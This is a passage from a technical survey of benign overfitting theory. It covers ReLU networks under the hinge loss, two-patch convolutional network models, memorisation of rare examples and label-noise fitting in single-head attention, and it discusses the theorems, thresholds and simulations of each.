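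At the start of training, every example is likely to have a carrier, which is an active neuron with the right sign. A random neuron is active on a given example with probability one half, so the chance that none of the m neurons with the right sign is active on it is 2^(−m). With m = 20 and 2,000 examples, the chance that any example lacks a carrier is below 0.2 per cent. The width therefore only has to grow logarithmically with the number of examples.

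The harder step is to show that a flipped example keeps at least one of its carriers later in training. The correctly labelled examples far outnumber the flipped ones, and a long run of their updates to one neuron could make that neuron's sum on a flipped example negative. The hinge loss prevents this, because correctly labelled examples near a margin of 1 rarely trigger an update. In the example above, the proof's bounds imply that each of them takes part in at most about 1.3 per cent of the later steps, plus a fixed number of extra steps. Their combined effect on a flipped example's carrier is then about 1 per cent of the effect of the flipped example's own updates.

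The proof must also rule out the opposite problem, in which the flipped examples reverse the neurons that the correctly labelled examples rely on. Most neurons start the second phase active on all the correctly labelled examples of one class and on none of the other. The flipped examples would need about n/(8η) updates to disturb a fifth of these neurons, but they make at most about n/(10η).

The neuron that carries a flipped example can change during training. If the example reaches a margin of 1 and later falls slightly below 1, some neuron must still have a sum of about 1/m or more on it, because at most m neurons contribute to the margin. That neuron can carry the example from then on.

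### When flipped examples stop mattering

Some neurons could help the network fit a flipped example's wrong label. At γ = 0.005, the correctly labelled examples lower each such neuron's sum on the flipped example by about 5η per step, while the flipped example's own update raises it by only η. Within two steps, all of these neurons are inactive on that example.

The neurons of the example's true class respond to it instead. If its true label is +1 and its recorded label is −1, the adding neurons have positive sums on it because of the signal, so the network predicts +1. At the end of the first phase, its margin is about −0.67 and its hinge loss is about 1.67, higher than at the start of training. Since the loss is positive and some neurons are active, the example continues to update the network. Each update lowers an adding neuron's sum on it by η. When all these sums have fallen to zero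 or below, no neuron is active on the example, so the output is 0, the loss is 1, and the example stops updating the network.

So the network partly memorises each flipped example. The network's noise component contains enough of that example's input noise to cancel the signal, but not enough to produce the wrong label.

The upper limit of c/k on the signal strength ensures that this cancellation does little harm to the other examples. Each time a flipped example lowers a neuron's sum on itself by η, it also lowers that neuron's sum on each correctly labelled example by ηγ. Together, the k flipped examples lower the sum on a correctly labelled example by about kγ times as much as each lowers its own. In the numerical example, kγ is 0.025. George and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for stronger signals.

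The network has enough capacity to fit the wrong labels. In these dimensions, some linear classifier w fits all the labels, and two ReLU neurons can copy it exactly, since σ(⟨w, x⟩) − σ(⟨−w, x⟩) = ⟨w, x⟩. But gradient descent starting from small random weights doesn't find such a solution.

A leaky ReLU network cannot end up in this state. All its neurons respond to every example, so an example with a margin below 1 keeps changing all of them. Karhadkar and colleagues trained leaky networks on the same loss and found only benign and harmful overfitting. To prove that training fits every label, they bound the number of updates by a multiple of 1/α². This bound is infinite for an ordinary ReLU, where α = 0, so it gives no guarantee there. When γ is well above 1/n, both kinds of network can predict well, but only the leaky one must also fit the wrong labels.

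### Harmful overfitting despite a perfect classifier

In this data model, the input noise is perpendicular to v, so the sign of ⟨v, x⟩ gives the correct label for every input for any γ > 0. In the data studied by Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett and by Xu and Gu, noise can also point along the signal direction, so when the signal is weak the two classes overlap and no classifier can avoid errors. George and colleagues emphasise this difference because in their setting, harmful overfitting means that gradient descent misses a perfect classifier that the network could represent.

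Their proof applies the tally to w_lin, the adding neurons' weights minus the subtracting ones', because the network's error is again at least half that of w_lin. Let Tᵢ be the number of updates that example i makes to the whole network and T the total for all examples. On a fresh input,

- the signal part of w_lin contributes at most ηγT to the score times the true label;
- the noise part has a length of about η times the square root of ΣTᵢ², which is at least ηT/√(2n).

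The lower bound on the noise holds because 2n numbers that add up to T have the smallest sum of squares when they are all equal. The proof uses ηT/(2√n) instead, to allow for small overlaps between noise vectors. A fresh input overlaps with this noise by about 1/√d of its length, so the ratio of signal to noise is at most about

γT / (T/(2√(nd))) = 2γ√(nd)

The number of updates cancels, so neither longer training nor a different step size would help. The explicit condition in the appendix is γ ≤ 1/(6√(nd)), which makes this ratio at most about one third. The formula for linear classifiers then gives w_lin an error of at least about 0.37, so the network's error is at least about 0.18. George and colleagues use slightly looser estimates and get a lower bound of 1/8.

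In this case, the network needs at least about n/η updates to give all 2n examples a margin of 1, so the noise component of w_lin is long, at least about √n/2. Correctly labelled and flipped examples contribute to it in the same way, because the signal is too weak to help either kind. This is why the theorem holds even when all the labels are correct.

Although a perfect classifier exists, there may be no method that can find it from 2n examples. Suppose that all the labels are correct and that v is equally likely to point in any direction. The data then show only that v has an inner product of √γ with every vector ŷᵢxᵢ. The unit vectors with this property form a sphere, and all of them are equally likely to be v. By symmetry, the best prediction for a new input uses the centre of that sphere, which points in the same direction as the minimum-norm linear classifier. For 2n examples, that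 classifier has t ≈ γ√(2nd). At the upper limit of the explicit condition, t is about 0.24, which gives an error of about 0.41. No training method could do better on average over the possible directions of v. The failure is therefore due at least as much to a lack of information in the data as to gradient descent.

### The signal strengths that remain open

The appendix gives explicit constants for γ, which show how much the theorems leave uncovered. For n = 1,000, k = 5, d = 10¹⁰ and a failure probability of 0.1, the ranges are as follows. (The theorems also require n to exceed constants that the appendix doesn't specify.)

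| Signal strength γ | Result |
|---|---|
| up to 0.00000005 | harmful overfitting |
| 0.00000005 to 0.00037 | not covered |
| 0.00037 to 0.0008 | benign overfitting |
| 0.0008 to 0.003 | not covered |
| 0.003 to 0.0056 | no overfitting |
| above 0.0056 | not covered |

The widest gap, between harmful and benign overfitting, spans a factor of about 7,000, which is √(n log(n/δ)) apart from constants. Much of this gap arises because the benign proof requires a fresh input's noise to have a small overlap with each of the 2n training noise vectors separately, which again ignores how far the overlaps cancel. Xu and Gu's theorem for ReLU networks with the logistic loss holds down to 1/√(nd), apart from a logarithmic factor. George and colleagues suggest, based on these results together, that overfitting is benign from roughly 1/√(nd) to 1/n, but this is not yet proved for the hinge loss.

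The no-overfitting range is narrow unless wrong labels are very rare. With the explicit constants, it runs from 3/n to 1/(36k), so it disappears once about 0.9 per cent of the labels are wrong.

### Simulations and a correction

George and colleagues ran simulations with far fewer dimensions and more wrong labels than their theorems allow. One simulation compared the hinge loss with the logistic loss, using n = 100, d = 800 and 10 per cent of the labels flipped. Under the hinge loss, examples near a margin of 1 repeatedly stopped and resumed contributing to the updates, so the loss curves became erratic as training approached a perfect fit.

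Another set of simulations varied γ and n, with 1,000 dimensions and 5 per cent of the labels flipped. The loss on the flipped training examples showed a clear transition between fitting and not fitting them. When n was large and γ small, the network failed to fit even some correctly labelled examples. The paper attributes this to the noise vectors no longer being nearly orthogonal.

The loss on fresh inputs also changed sharply, roughly along the curve γ = 0.6/n. The appendix presents this as evidence for the predicted boundary between benign and harmful overfitting. But the theorems place 1/n at the boundary between benign overfitting and no overfitting, and suggest that harmful overfitting begins near 1/√(nd). The discrepancy probably arises because the plot shows hinge loss rather than the share of inputs misclassified. By the counting rules, a fresh input has a typical margin of about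 γn/(1+γn), so its hinge loss is about 1/(1+γn). This loss falls from near 1 to near 0 around γ = 1/n, even if the network already classifies almost every input correctly at much weaker signals, so the plot gives little evidence about where harmful overfitting begins.

While preparing the supplement to their conference paper, George and colleagues found a mistake in the proof of a lemma about the starting weights. Their first repair increased the number of examples needed for the benign theorem to order 1/δ, where δ is the failure probability. They reduced this to order log(1/δ) in the published version, and the revised text of November 2023 has the same condition. When δ is 1 per cent, 1/δ is 100 and log(1/δ) is about 4.6.

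## Convolutional networks: following signal and noise through training

A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, to one piece of an image after another. The theory of benign overfitting uses a toy version in which each input has only two pieces, or patches. One patch holds the signal and the other holds only input noise, so a filter receives them separately, whereas the neurons in the last two sections received their sum. This makes it possible to track, at every step of gradient descent, how much of the signal a filter has learned and how much of each training example it has memorised.

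*Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) introduced this method of tracking signal and noise through training for correctly labelled data. Kou and colleagues extended it to flipped labels and to the ordinary ReLU.

### One coefficient for the signal and one for each example

Each input consists of two patches in random order. One is y·μ, where y is the true label and μ is a fixed signal vector. The other is a Gaussian noise vector ξ with variance σ² in each of its d coordinates. Since ξ has a length of about σ√d, the signal-to-noise ratio is SNR = ‖μ‖/(σ√d). The signal strength γ is SNR²/(1 + SNR²), which is close to SNR² when the signal is weak.

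The network has m filters that add to the output and m that subtract from it. With activation function φ,

f(x) = (1/m)·Σ₊[φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)] − (1/m)·Σ₋[φ(⟨w, yμ⟩) + φ(⟨w, ξ⟩)]

Training uses the logistic loss and starts from small random weights w₀. Every step of gradient descent adds some multiple of μ and some multiple of each training example's noise patch to a filter, so at any time

w = w₀ ± g·μ/‖μ‖² + ρ₁·ξ₁/‖ξ₁‖² + … + ρₙ·ξₙ/‖ξₙ‖²

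with a plus sign for adding filters and a minus sign for subtracting ones. The number g is the signal coefficient and ρᵢ is the noise coefficient of example i. (Both papers write γ for the signal coefficient.) The squared lengths in the denominators make the coefficients easy to read: g is roughly the amount by which training has changed the filter's response to the signal, and ρᵢ is the same for the noise patch of example i. In the terms used for linear classifiers, the signal component of a filter is about g/‖μ‖, and its noise component is the sum of the ρ terms.

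An example's noise coefficient grows only in the filters that count towards its recorded label. It falls only a little in the other filters, because the activation function is flat once a filter's response to ξᵢ is negative, and the example then stops changing that filter. The network therefore stores a cat image labelled "dog" almost entirely in its dog filters.

### A race between signal and noise

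Cao and colleagues used the activation φ(s) = max(0, s)^q with q above 2, which is much steeper than a ReLU for large inputs and much flatter for small ones. In one step of size η,

- g rises by (η‖μ‖²/(nm)) · Σᵢ hᵢ·φ′(⟨w, yᵢμ⟩);
- ρᵢ rises by (η‖ξᵢ‖²/(nm)) · hᵢ·φ′(⟨w, ξᵢ⟩) in the filters that favour example i's label.

Here hᵢ = 1/(1+e^(uᵢ)) is the weight of an example with margin uᵢ in the update. This weight is about 1/2 early in training. The slope φ′(s) is q·s^(q−1), so larger responses grow faster, and by the time one response reaches a size of about 1, the other is still much smaller.

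The time this takes is easy to estimate. A quantity that starts at s₀ and grows at rate c·s^(q−1) reaches 1 after a time of about 1/(c·s₀^(q−2)). Let σ₀ be the standard deviation of the starting weights. The response to the signal starts at about σ₀‖μ‖, and all the examples of a class push it the same way. The response to one noise patch starts higher, at about σ₀σ√d, but only one example pushes it. Up to constants, the two times are

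- for the signal, m / (η·σ₀^(q−2)·‖μ‖^q);
- for the noise, nm / (η·σ₀^(q−2)·(σ√d)^q).

The second divided by the first is n·SNR^q. If this ratio is large, the network learns the signal faster than it memorises the noise, and if it is small, the reverse happens.

Cao and colleagues proved this up to logarithmic factors. If the signal coefficient grows large first, the noise coefficients stay near the size of the starting responses, and the test loss becomes almost as small as the training loss. If the noise coefficients grow large first, the signal coefficient stays near its starting scale and the test loss remains above a constant. A second stage of training then brings the training loss arbitrarily close to zero without changing the outcome in either case. The proof requires a very high dimension d, at least of order m⁴n⁴ for q = 3.

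All the labels in this result are correct, so in the benign half, a network that has learned the signal fits every example without memorising anything. It does not overfit in the sense of fitting wrong labels. Cao and colleagues remark that flipped labels would not change their key message, but a network whose noise coefficients stay near zero could not fit flipped labels. To fit them, it would have to both learn the signal and memorise noise.

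### Why ordinary ReLU filters learn both

With the ordinary ReLU, the slope is 1 for every positive response, however small, so neither response accelerates and nothing is won or lost early. Flipped examples now enter the update of the signal coefficient with a minus sign, because their signal patch belongs to the opposite class from their label:

- g rises by (η‖μ‖²/(nm)) · (sum of hᵢ over correctly labelled examples − sum of hᵢ over flipped examples), where both sums run over the examples whose signal patch activates the filter;
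- ρᵢ rises by (η‖ξᵢ‖²/(nm)) · hᵢ if the filter favours example i's label and its response to ξᵢ is positive.

Suppose for the moment that all the weights hᵢ are equal to some h. A filter responds to the signal patches of one true class, which is about n/2 examples. A share 1 − p of them raises g and a share p lowers it, so the net push is h(1−2p)n/2. The filter favours the recorded labels of about n/2 examples and responds to the noise patches of about half of these, so the sum of its noise coefficients gets a push of hn/4. Dividing one by the other gives

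g / (ρ₁ + … + ρₙ) ≈ 2(1−2p)·SNR²

where the sum includes only the growing coefficients. The weight h has cancelled. It shrinks by orders of magnitude as the examples become well fitted, but it slows both kinds of learning equally, so the ratio after ten steps is about the same as after ten thousand. Kou and colleagues prove that for every filter the ratio stays of order SNR² throughout training.

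The proof has to justify both simplifications. The first is that the set of noise patches that activate a filter does not shrink. Once a filter that favours an example's label responds to that example's noise patch, updates from the example keep raising the response, and other examples affect it only through the small overlaps between noise patches. The signal has almost no effect on the response because it sits in a different patch. Separate patches therefore prevent a problem that could occur in the hinge-loss networks of the previous section, where a strong signal could push a neuron's whole sum on a flipped example below zero and stop the network from fitting it.

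The second simplification, equal weights, fails if the flipped examples lag so far behind that their larger weights make g decrease. Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett had ruled this out for leaky ReLU networks, but their argument relied on the activation's rounded-off corner. Kou and colleagues show that when d is well above n‖μ‖²/σ², the signal adds little to an example's margin, which is nearly the average of the example's own noise coefficients over the m filters of its label. They therefore only need to compare noise coefficients, and here too an example that falls behind catches up. As a result, any two weights stay within a constant factor of each other, and if the flip probability is small enough, the correctly labelled examples always outweigh the flipped ones.

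### The threshold

By the end of training, the noise coefficients that matter are of order 1, because each example gets most of its margin from its own noise patch. Their sum is of order n, so g is of order n·SNR². The noise component has a length of about √n/(σ√d), and its response to a fresh noise patch is typically σ times that, or √(n/d). The ratio of the two responses on a fresh input is

n·SNR² / √(n/d) = SNR²·√(nd) = √n·‖μ‖²/(σ²√d)

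Its square, n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d), is the quantity in the theorem of Kou and colleagues. For suitable constants,

- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at least C₁σ⁴d, the error on noisy test labels is at most p + exp(−n‖μ‖⁴/(C₂σ⁴d));
- if n‖μ‖⁴ is at most C₃σ⁴d, it is at least p + 0.1.

In both cases the network fits every training label. The theorem assumes that SNR² is well below 1/n, which makes SNR² and γ nearly equal. The condition for benign overfitting is then that γ√(nd) is large. The max-margin linear classifier has the same threshold, γ = 1/√(nd).

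The table gives the responses for 100 examples in 1,000,000 dimensions with σ = 1, leaving out constant factors.

| Length of μ | Signal strength γ | Response to the signal | Response to a memorised noise patch | Response to a fresh noise patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 50 | 0.0025 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.01 |

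In the third row, memorised noise is 25 times as strong as the signal on a training example, so the network can easily fit a wrong label. On a fresh input, the noise is only a quarter as strong as the signal. A network with the cubed activation of Cao and colleagues would do much worse on the same data, because the steep activation amplifies whichever starts out larger, which is the noise when the signal is weak. Their criterion requires n·SNR³ to exceed 1, which needs a μ of length 215 instead of 10, although their proof does not cover a dimension this low.

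The proof of the lower bound shows how memorised noise causes errors. Kou and colleagues add up the noise patches of all training examples labelled +1 and scale the sum down to a vector v of length at most 0.06σ. A fresh noise patch has length about σ√d, so shifting it by v changes the probability of any event by at most 0.03. But the filters have memorised the patches that make up v, so for any noise patch ξ, the shift changes the network's output on ξ or on −ξ by more than the signal can offset. At least one of the four patches ξ, −ξ, ξ + v and −ξ + v must therefore produce an output larger than the signal's. Since all four are almost equally likely, such patches make up at least 22 per cent of the distribution. The network misclassifies each of them for one of the two true labels, so the clean test error is at least 11 per cent. The argument does not depend on wrong labels, so it also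 holds for p = 0.

Kou and colleagues tested the threshold on 20 training examples with p = 0.1, σ = 1 and m = 10. They varied d from 100 to 1,100 and the length of μ from 1 to 11, and ran gradient descent for 100 steps, which brought the training loss below 0.01 in every setting. They present a map of the test errors, with a cutoff at 0.2, as support for the theorem. According to the theorem, the boundary should follow ‖μ‖ ∝ d^(1/4), so multiplying d by 11 requires a signal only 1.8 times as long. At d = 100 and ‖μ‖ = 5, the test error fell to 0.1, the lowest possible value for these labels.

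The simulation is small, and much of it lies outside the theorem's conditions. On average only two of the 20 labels are wrong, and about one training set in eight has no wrong labels. The theorem requires d to be well above n² (400 here), and its last step requires p to be below 1/22. In the run at d = 100, the largest and smallest margins never differed by more than 6. Kou and colleagues take this to confirm that the weights stay balanced, but a gap of 6 allows one example to have up to 400 times the weight of another. The result is better read as a sign that benign overfitting extends beyond the theorem's conditions than as a test of the proof's mechanism.

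### Data that no linear classifier can learn

In the tasks described so far, the best classifier was always linear. *Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks for XOR Data* (Meng, Zou and Cao, 2023) shows that these networks can also do well on a task where it is not. The signal patch is a + b or −a − b for the label +1, and a − b or −a + b for the label −1, where a and b are perpendicular vectors. In this exclusive-or (XOR) pattern, the label depends on whether the signs of a and b agree. An input and its negative are equally likely and have the same label, but a linear classifier without a bias term gives them opposite labels, so it is right exactly half the time.

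A ReLU network can solve the task by using different filters to learn different directions. An adding filter grows towards a + b if its random starting weights point more that way, and towards −a − b otherwise. Filters of both kinds raise the output for the label +1, because a ReLU never returns a negative number. The subtracting filters grow towards a − b or its negative in the same way.

Meng and colleagues proved that the threshold again depends on how n‖μ‖⁴ compares with σ⁴d, where ‖μ‖ is the common length of the four signal patches. The harder task therefore raises the threshold by at most a constant factor. Their theorem requires the cosine of the angle between a + b and a − b to be below 1/2, because two examples' weights in an update can differ by a factor of about 2, and the signals of the two classes could cancel if the cosine were larger. A second theorem covers more similar signals,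 with larger starting weights, but leaves a gap between the conditions for benign and harmful overfitting.

Their simulations used the harder case, with a cosine of 0.8 and a tenth of the labels flipped. One set fixed d = 200 and varied n from 4 to 598, and another fixed n = 80 and varied d from 10 to 406. The lines of equal accuracy were straight when plotted against the right combination of the other quantities, as n‖μ‖⁴/(σ⁴d) predicts. This suggests that the restriction on the angle comes from the proof.

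Training methods such as sharpness-aware training, or gradient descent with labels flipped on purpose, aim to lower the threshold itself.

### Memorising rare examples can help

All these models treat memorised noise as never helpful and sometimes harmful. Xu and Chen (2025) argue in *Rethinking Benign Overfitting in Two-Layer Neural Networks* that this does not match practice. Real images contain a lot of input noise, so they should often fall on the harmful side of the threshold, yet large networks rarely show the predicted harm.

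Networks trained on ordinary data sets, where most labels are right, predict well after a perfect fit. *When is early stopping beneficial under label noise?* (2026) reports that larger convolutional networks performed best on test data once they had fitted all the wrong labels, even when there were many. But in the CIFAR-10 experiments of Zhang and colleagues, test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Fitting wrong labels did some harm there, though less than a clean split between benign and harmful overfitting would suggest.

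Xu and Chen's main evidence that memorising helps comes from Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They define how far a training method memorises example i as

(probability that the trained network predicts i's label) − (the same probability when i is left out of training)

A typical image of a cat scores near 0, because a network can learn to classify it from the other cats. A mislabelled cat scores near 1, and so does a correctly labelled cat that looks unlike all the others. Computing the score exactly would take millions of training runs, so Feldman and Zhang trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the data, and compared the networks trained on a given example with those trained without it.

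On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, about 32 per cent of the training examples had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number at random lowered it by about 2.6. On CIFAR-100, which has small images in 100 classes, Feldman and Zhang found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image clearly raised accuracy on a test image. Removing the training images in these pairs lowered test accuracy from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. Nearly all of this loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, where accuracy fell from 72 to 45 per cent.

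Some of this benefit is an artefact of CIFAR-100, which has many near-duplicates and photographs from the same series. The strongest pairs were almost always of this kind, but more than 80 per cent of the pairs were weaker, and most of those showed similar but separate scenes.

Image collections have a long tail of rare varieties, many of which appear only once in the training set. A network can learn such a variety only by memorising its single example. It cannot tell a rare but correctly labelled example from a mislabelled one, so a method that memorises the first kind will also memorise the second. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) concludes that memorising helps when few labels are wrong and may hurt when many are.

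*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) bounds the test error caused by label noise in a linear regression model. Each input combines a few features, some common and some so rare that they occur once in the training data. The minimum-norm solution learns most of these rare features from their one occurrence and can predict labels for combinations of features that were not in the training data. If a test input contains t rare features, the expected squared error from label noise is at most about t times the variance of that noise. Label errors average out across the many examples of a common feature, but the estimate for a feature with a single example includes that example's full error.

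A similar benefit appeared in networks trained to add three handwritten digits. Some training inputs contained a character from another alphabet that appeared only once. Networks that processed each image separately before adding could handle new inputs with two such characters, provided they had memorised the training set. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, prevented memorisation and made the predictions much worse.

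Feldman and Zhang also have evidence on where a network stores what it memorises. They trained a network on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only the final, linear layer on random subsets, keeping the earlier layers fixed. Leaving an example out now made almost no difference. Only 38 examples scored above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The earlier layers had already placed the memorised images close to others with the same label. This roughly fits the two-patch theory, in which the memorisation also happens in the filters and the output layer is fixed.

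### Input noise that differs between classes

The two-patch model rules out a long tail because it assumes that the noise patch in a new input is unrelated to the training examples and to the label. Xu and Chen drop the assumption about the label. In their model, there are several classes, and an input of class c has one patch with a fixed feature vector u_c and another with noise A_c·ζ, where ζ has independent, symmetric coordinates of variance 1 and the matrix A_c depends on the class. For example, noise in photographs of boats may vary mostly along some directions, and noise in photographs of birds along others.

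Their result depends on how strongly the noise of one class overlaps with that of another. Let O(c, c′) be the average squared inner product between a noise patch of class c and an independent one of class c′, and let n_c be the number of training examples of class c. (In matrix terms, O(c, c′) is the squared Frobenius norm of A_cᵀA_c′.) For each other class c′, two ratios matter:

- the signal-to-noise ratio, n_c²·‖u_c‖⁴ / (n_c′·O(c, c′));
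- the noise correlation ratio, n_c·O(c, c) / (n_c′·O(c, c′)).

If the first quantity is large for every c′, the test error on class c is exponentially small in it. If the second is large, the test error is small on the long-tailed inputs of the class. Xu and Chen prove harmful overfitting, with an error above a constant, only when both are small.

The second ratio compares how strongly fresh noise from class c activates what the network has memorised from class c with how strongly it activates what the network has memorised from another class. A linear classifier gains nothing from this difference, because the noise is symmetric and the classifier's response to it is negative as often as positive. A layer of ReLU filters discards the negative responses and adds up the positive ones, so a stronger overlap of either sign raises the score of the correct class.

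The noise in this model therefore carries some information about the label. If each class has one direction along which its noise varies most, with a random sign, the data resemble the XOR patterns of Meng and colleagues, where the label also depends on the direction of a patch and not on its sign. When the noise carries no information about the label, the original threshold still holds. If all classes have the same noise, with variance σ² in every direction, O(c, c′) is σ⁴d for every pair of classes. With two classes of equal size, the first ratio is then n‖u‖⁴/(2σ⁴d), again the quantity of Kou and colleagues, and the second ratio is 1, which does not help.

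The benefit from the second ratio has limits. The theorem uses the trained network to define long-tailed inputs as those whose noise activates the correct class's filters unusually strongly, so it comes close to assuming that these filters respond well. If all classes grow together, the noise correlation ratio does not change, so more data lowers the error bound only through the feature vectors. If only one class grows, the bound for the rare inputs of the others gets worse, because the network memorises more of the larger class's noise. Xu and Chen connect this to an earlier finding by Sagawa and colleagues that discarding examples from a majority group can lower the error on a minority. The mechanism is plausible, although a weaker upper bound does not prove a higher error.

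They tested the theory on artificial data with five classes, 1,000 dimensions and 100 training examples per class. With a high noise correlation ratio, accuracy was nearly perfect even when the feature vectors had almost no length. With negligible feature vectors, accuracy hardly changed as the classes grew from 10 to 200 examples each, as predicted. They raised the ratio by increasing the variation of the noise along a single direction. If that direction differs between classes, the highest ratio, 1,400, corresponds to a standard deviation more than 50 times that of any other direction. These runs show that class-specific noise can replace a feature, but they do not test the theorem's bound, because the theorem requires noise spread over many directions.

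On real images, Xu and Chen scored each training example by how much it adds to the squared Frobenius norm of its class's covariance matrix, which requires no training. Scrawled digits and odd-looking objects scored high. When they trained LeNet and ResNet-18 on the MNIST digits and CIFAR-10, removing high-scoring examples beforehand reduced accuracy far more than removing low-scoring ones. This agrees with Feldman and Zhang, although a comparison with random removal would have been more informative, because low-scoring images may be redundant. A mislabelled image would probably score high too, since it looks unlike the other images with its label.

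Xu and Chen's model has no wrong labels. Adding them would weaken the benefit. If two classes have equal size and each label is flipped with probability p, the filters of class c′ also memorise a share p of the noise patches of class c. A fresh input of class c then activates the wrong filters through these patches, even if the two kinds of noise do not overlap. By the same count of overlaps as before, the noise correlation ratio cannot exceed about (1−p)/p, which is 9 at p = 0.1, however distinctive the noise of each class is.

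## Attention models: memorising a wrong label by choosing a token

The convolutional networks of the previous section sum their responses to all patches of an input with equal weight. Attention, the central mechanism of transformers such as large language models, computes how much each piece of an input counts. Training can therefore fit a wrong label by shifting attention away from the piece that shows the true class, as well as by changing the weights applied to the uninformative pieces.

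The pieces, known as tokens, are vectors x₁, …, x_T. In the simplest model, a vector q gives each token a score ⟨q, x_t⟩, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

s_t = exp⟨q, x_t⟩ / (exp⟨q, x₁⟩ + … + exp⟨q, x_T⟩)

A readout vector r then gives the output:

f = s₁⟨r, x₁⟩ + … + s_T⟨r, x_T⟩

Suppose an input of true class +1 has two tokens. The readout is 2 on the token that shows the class and −0.2 on the other, which is pure noise. With equal attention on both tokens, the output is 0.9, and training could make it negative through the readout alone only by pushing the noise token's value below −2. If the noise token gets 95 per cent of the attention instead, the output is 0.05 × 2 − 0.95 × 0.2 = −0.09, which fits the wrong label, −1, with hardly any change to the readout. Attention can remove most of a mislabelled example's signal from the sum, whereas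 a linear classifier has to outweigh it.

### Two steps of gradient descent

In *Benign Overfitting in Single-Head Attention*, Magen, Shang and colleagues (2024) train q and r together. Their data extend the two-patch model. Each input has one signal token, μ₊ or μ₋ depending on the true label, and one or more Gaussian noise tokens ξ with variance 1 in each coordinate. The two signal vectors are at right angles to each other and to the noise. Both have length ‖μ‖, so SNR is ‖μ‖/√d. Each label flips with probability p.

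Gradient descent starts from q = 0 and r = 0. With one noise token per input, the readout then has the form

r = λ₊·μ₊ − λ₋·μ₋ + θ₁ŷ₁·ξ₁ + … + θₙŷₙ·ξₙ

The first two terms are its signal component, and the rest are its noise component. The attention vector q splits in the same way, but its coefficients have a different effect. A positive coefficient on ξᵢ increases the attention on example i's noise token.

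In their main simulation, Magen and colleagues used 200 examples in 40,000 dimensions, with ‖μ‖ = 30, p = 0.05 and a step size of 0.025. With these settings, the update rules give roughly the following values, where the fresh input's margin is measured against its true label.

| | Correctly labelled | Flipped | Fresh input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin after step 1 | 1.9 | −0.6 | 1.3 |
| Weight in step 2 | 0.13 | 0.66 | – |
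| Attention on signal token after step 2 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.53 |
| Margin after step 2 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

In the first step, all examples have the same weight and all tokens get the same share of attention. The readout on a signal token becomes (1−2p)·n·SNR²/2 times as large as the readout on an example's own noise token, a ratio of about 2 here. The model therefore predicts the true label for every example and misfits those with flipped labels.

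In the second step, the flipped examples have five times the weight of the others. Each example moves q towards whichever of its tokens better supports its recorded label. For a flipped example this is the noise token, which is nearly at right angles to all the others, so the change hardly affects other inputs. The readout also changes, but the new readout would leave a flipped example's margin at about zero if attention stayed equal, so fitting the wrong label depends on the shift in attention.

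Magen and colleagues prove that two steps are enough if SNR is at least of order 1/√n, d is at least of order n² log(n)/p², and p is below a small constant. For a fixed value of n·SNR², the clean test error is then at most exp(−√n/2) + exp(−cpd/n^1.5). The step size must fall within a window 2 per cent wide.

The theorem's general bounds on attention are weaker than the simulation suggests. With two tokens and the weakest signal the theorem allows, the signal token gets at least 0.023 of the attention in correctly labelled examples and at most 0.027 in flipped ones. These ranges overlap, so the bounds don't guarantee that attention differs between the two groups. If wrong labels are rare enough for the given signal strength, the lower bound for correctly labelled examples rises to one half.

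With a much smaller step size, the same simulation took about 150 steps to reach benign overfitting. A four-layer attention model took about 20 steps. In another test, with 500 examples and five tokens, overfitting was benign with only 1,000 dimensions, far fewer than n². With somewhat fewer dimensions the overfitting was harmful, and with the fewest the model could not fit the labels.

### When the model ignores the signal

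We can infer little about long training from two steps, so Magen and colleagues also studied the max-margin solution, the pair of vectors q and r that makes the smallest margin as large as possible when their lengths are limited. Its behaviour changes when SNR² is of order 1/n.

A comparison of lengths shows why. Treat all tokens as exactly orthogonal, and let q be long enough to select any one token in each training example. The readout must then give a margin of 1 to every selected token. For the correctly labelled examples of one class, of which there are about (n−k)/2, it can do so in two ways:

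- through their common signal token, which adds 1/‖μ‖² to the squared length of r;
- through their separate noise tokens, which adds (n−k)/(2d).

The shortest readout uses the signal when SNR² exceeds 2/(n−k). Otherwise it memorises every example, whether or not the label is correct, and attention ignores the signal token throughout the training set. A linear classifier still learns a little of a weak signal from each example, whereas the attention model learns none of it below this threshold.

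The theorems confirm this threshold up to constants. If SNR is at least C/√n, the model fits all labels and its clean test error goes to zero as d/n² grows. If SNR is at most a small constant times 1/√n and inputs have two tokens, the model still fits all labels, but its clean test error is at least 1/16. This is because a fresh noise token receives most of the attention with probability at least 1/4, and the readout on that token then has the wrong sign almost half the time.

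In a simulation with d = 900 and a tenth of the labels flipped, the boundary between good and bad test accuracy roughly followed SNR² = 2.1/n. The comparison of lengths gives 2.2/n. The agreement may be partly luck, because the simulation used ordinary gradient descent and too few dimensions for the theorem to apply. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) gives a condition of the same order for transformers trained on slightly perturbed inputs.

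This requirement is much stricter than the one for convolutional networks, where the threshold is SNR² = 1/√(nd). With 100 examples in 1,000,000 dimensions, that threshold is 0.0001, compared with about 0.02 for the max-margin attention model. Some of the difference may come from the training rule, because the convolutional result applies to gradient descent itself. For attention, the two-step theorem does not cover signals below the 1/√n level.

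### Training the attention alone

Sakamoto and Sato (2024) appear to find the opposite in *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism*. In their theorem, overfitting is benign when SNR² is well below 1/n, and the model doesn't fit the wrong labels at all when SNR² is well above 1/n.

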